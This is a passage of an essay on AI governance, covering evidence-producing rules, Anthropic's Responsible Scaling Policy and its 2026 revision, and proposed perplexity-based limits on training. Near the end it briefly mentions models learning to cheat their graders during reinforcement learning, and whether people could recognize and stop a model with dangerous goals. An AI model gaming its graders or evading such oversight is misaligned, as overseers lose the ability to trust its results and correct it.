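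They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a useful warning about motives, but it doesn't show that the demand is mistaken for AI. The warnings about tobacco, acid rain and the ozone layer proved right, but people have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small. The danger of smoking was also easier to demonstrate, because researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers.

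The proposal for evidence-producing rules does not depend on that comparison. The best argument for it is that the rules would be a small burden compared with a ban and would help whichever side is right. Casper and colleagues answer the fear that such rules will lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. That may be too trusting, since lawmakers can misread evidence, but keeping them ignorant for that reason is hard to defend. A more serious limitation is that none of the 15 measures specifies which findings should make a developer stop.

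### Triggers agreed in advance

People who agree in advance which results will trigger action cannot easily change the standard afterwards. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy named levels of model ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

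Parts of this worked. Anthropic says in its review of the policy that the commitment led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

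The thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. They were enough for Anthropic to bring in the safeguards, because its own policy required caution in case of doubt. They were a weak basis for persuading governments and rivals to act, because Anthropic then had to show that the risk was high.

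In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, and it requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's reasons included the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and its expectation that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

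In the earlier example, a company that waits while a rival releases an equally dangerous system puts itself at a disadvantage without removing the danger. This argument is sound, but it was equally sound in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and any other company could use it too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. At the least, a trigger gives little assurance if the company it binds can remove it when it becomes inconvenient. A joint agreement or a law would deal with both problems, since it would bind the rivals too.

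OpenAI proposed something of this kind in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model in training reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, then

perplexity = *e*^(average of −ln *p*)

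A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not train models below an agreed perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

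A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. That would put the burden of proof on developers, as in aviation. Downes (2026), commenting on the post, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His suspicion is reasonable as long as the companies decide when a limit may move.

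Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has doubts about using loss as the limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and behave as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

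A limit on loss would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to cheat their graders. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was relaxed.

A company could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They add that Pachocki had already conceded several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing figures between companies. They still think the limit would do some good alongside other measures, and that it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

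Even a perfect measure of this sort would track only what AI can do. The milestone for lifting the limit concerns whether people could recognize and stop a model with dangerous goals, and there is far less evidence about that. Developers could define the milestone now, for example as a success rate in surprise drills. If they leave it vague, they will have to argue about it later, when every week of waiting costs them money.
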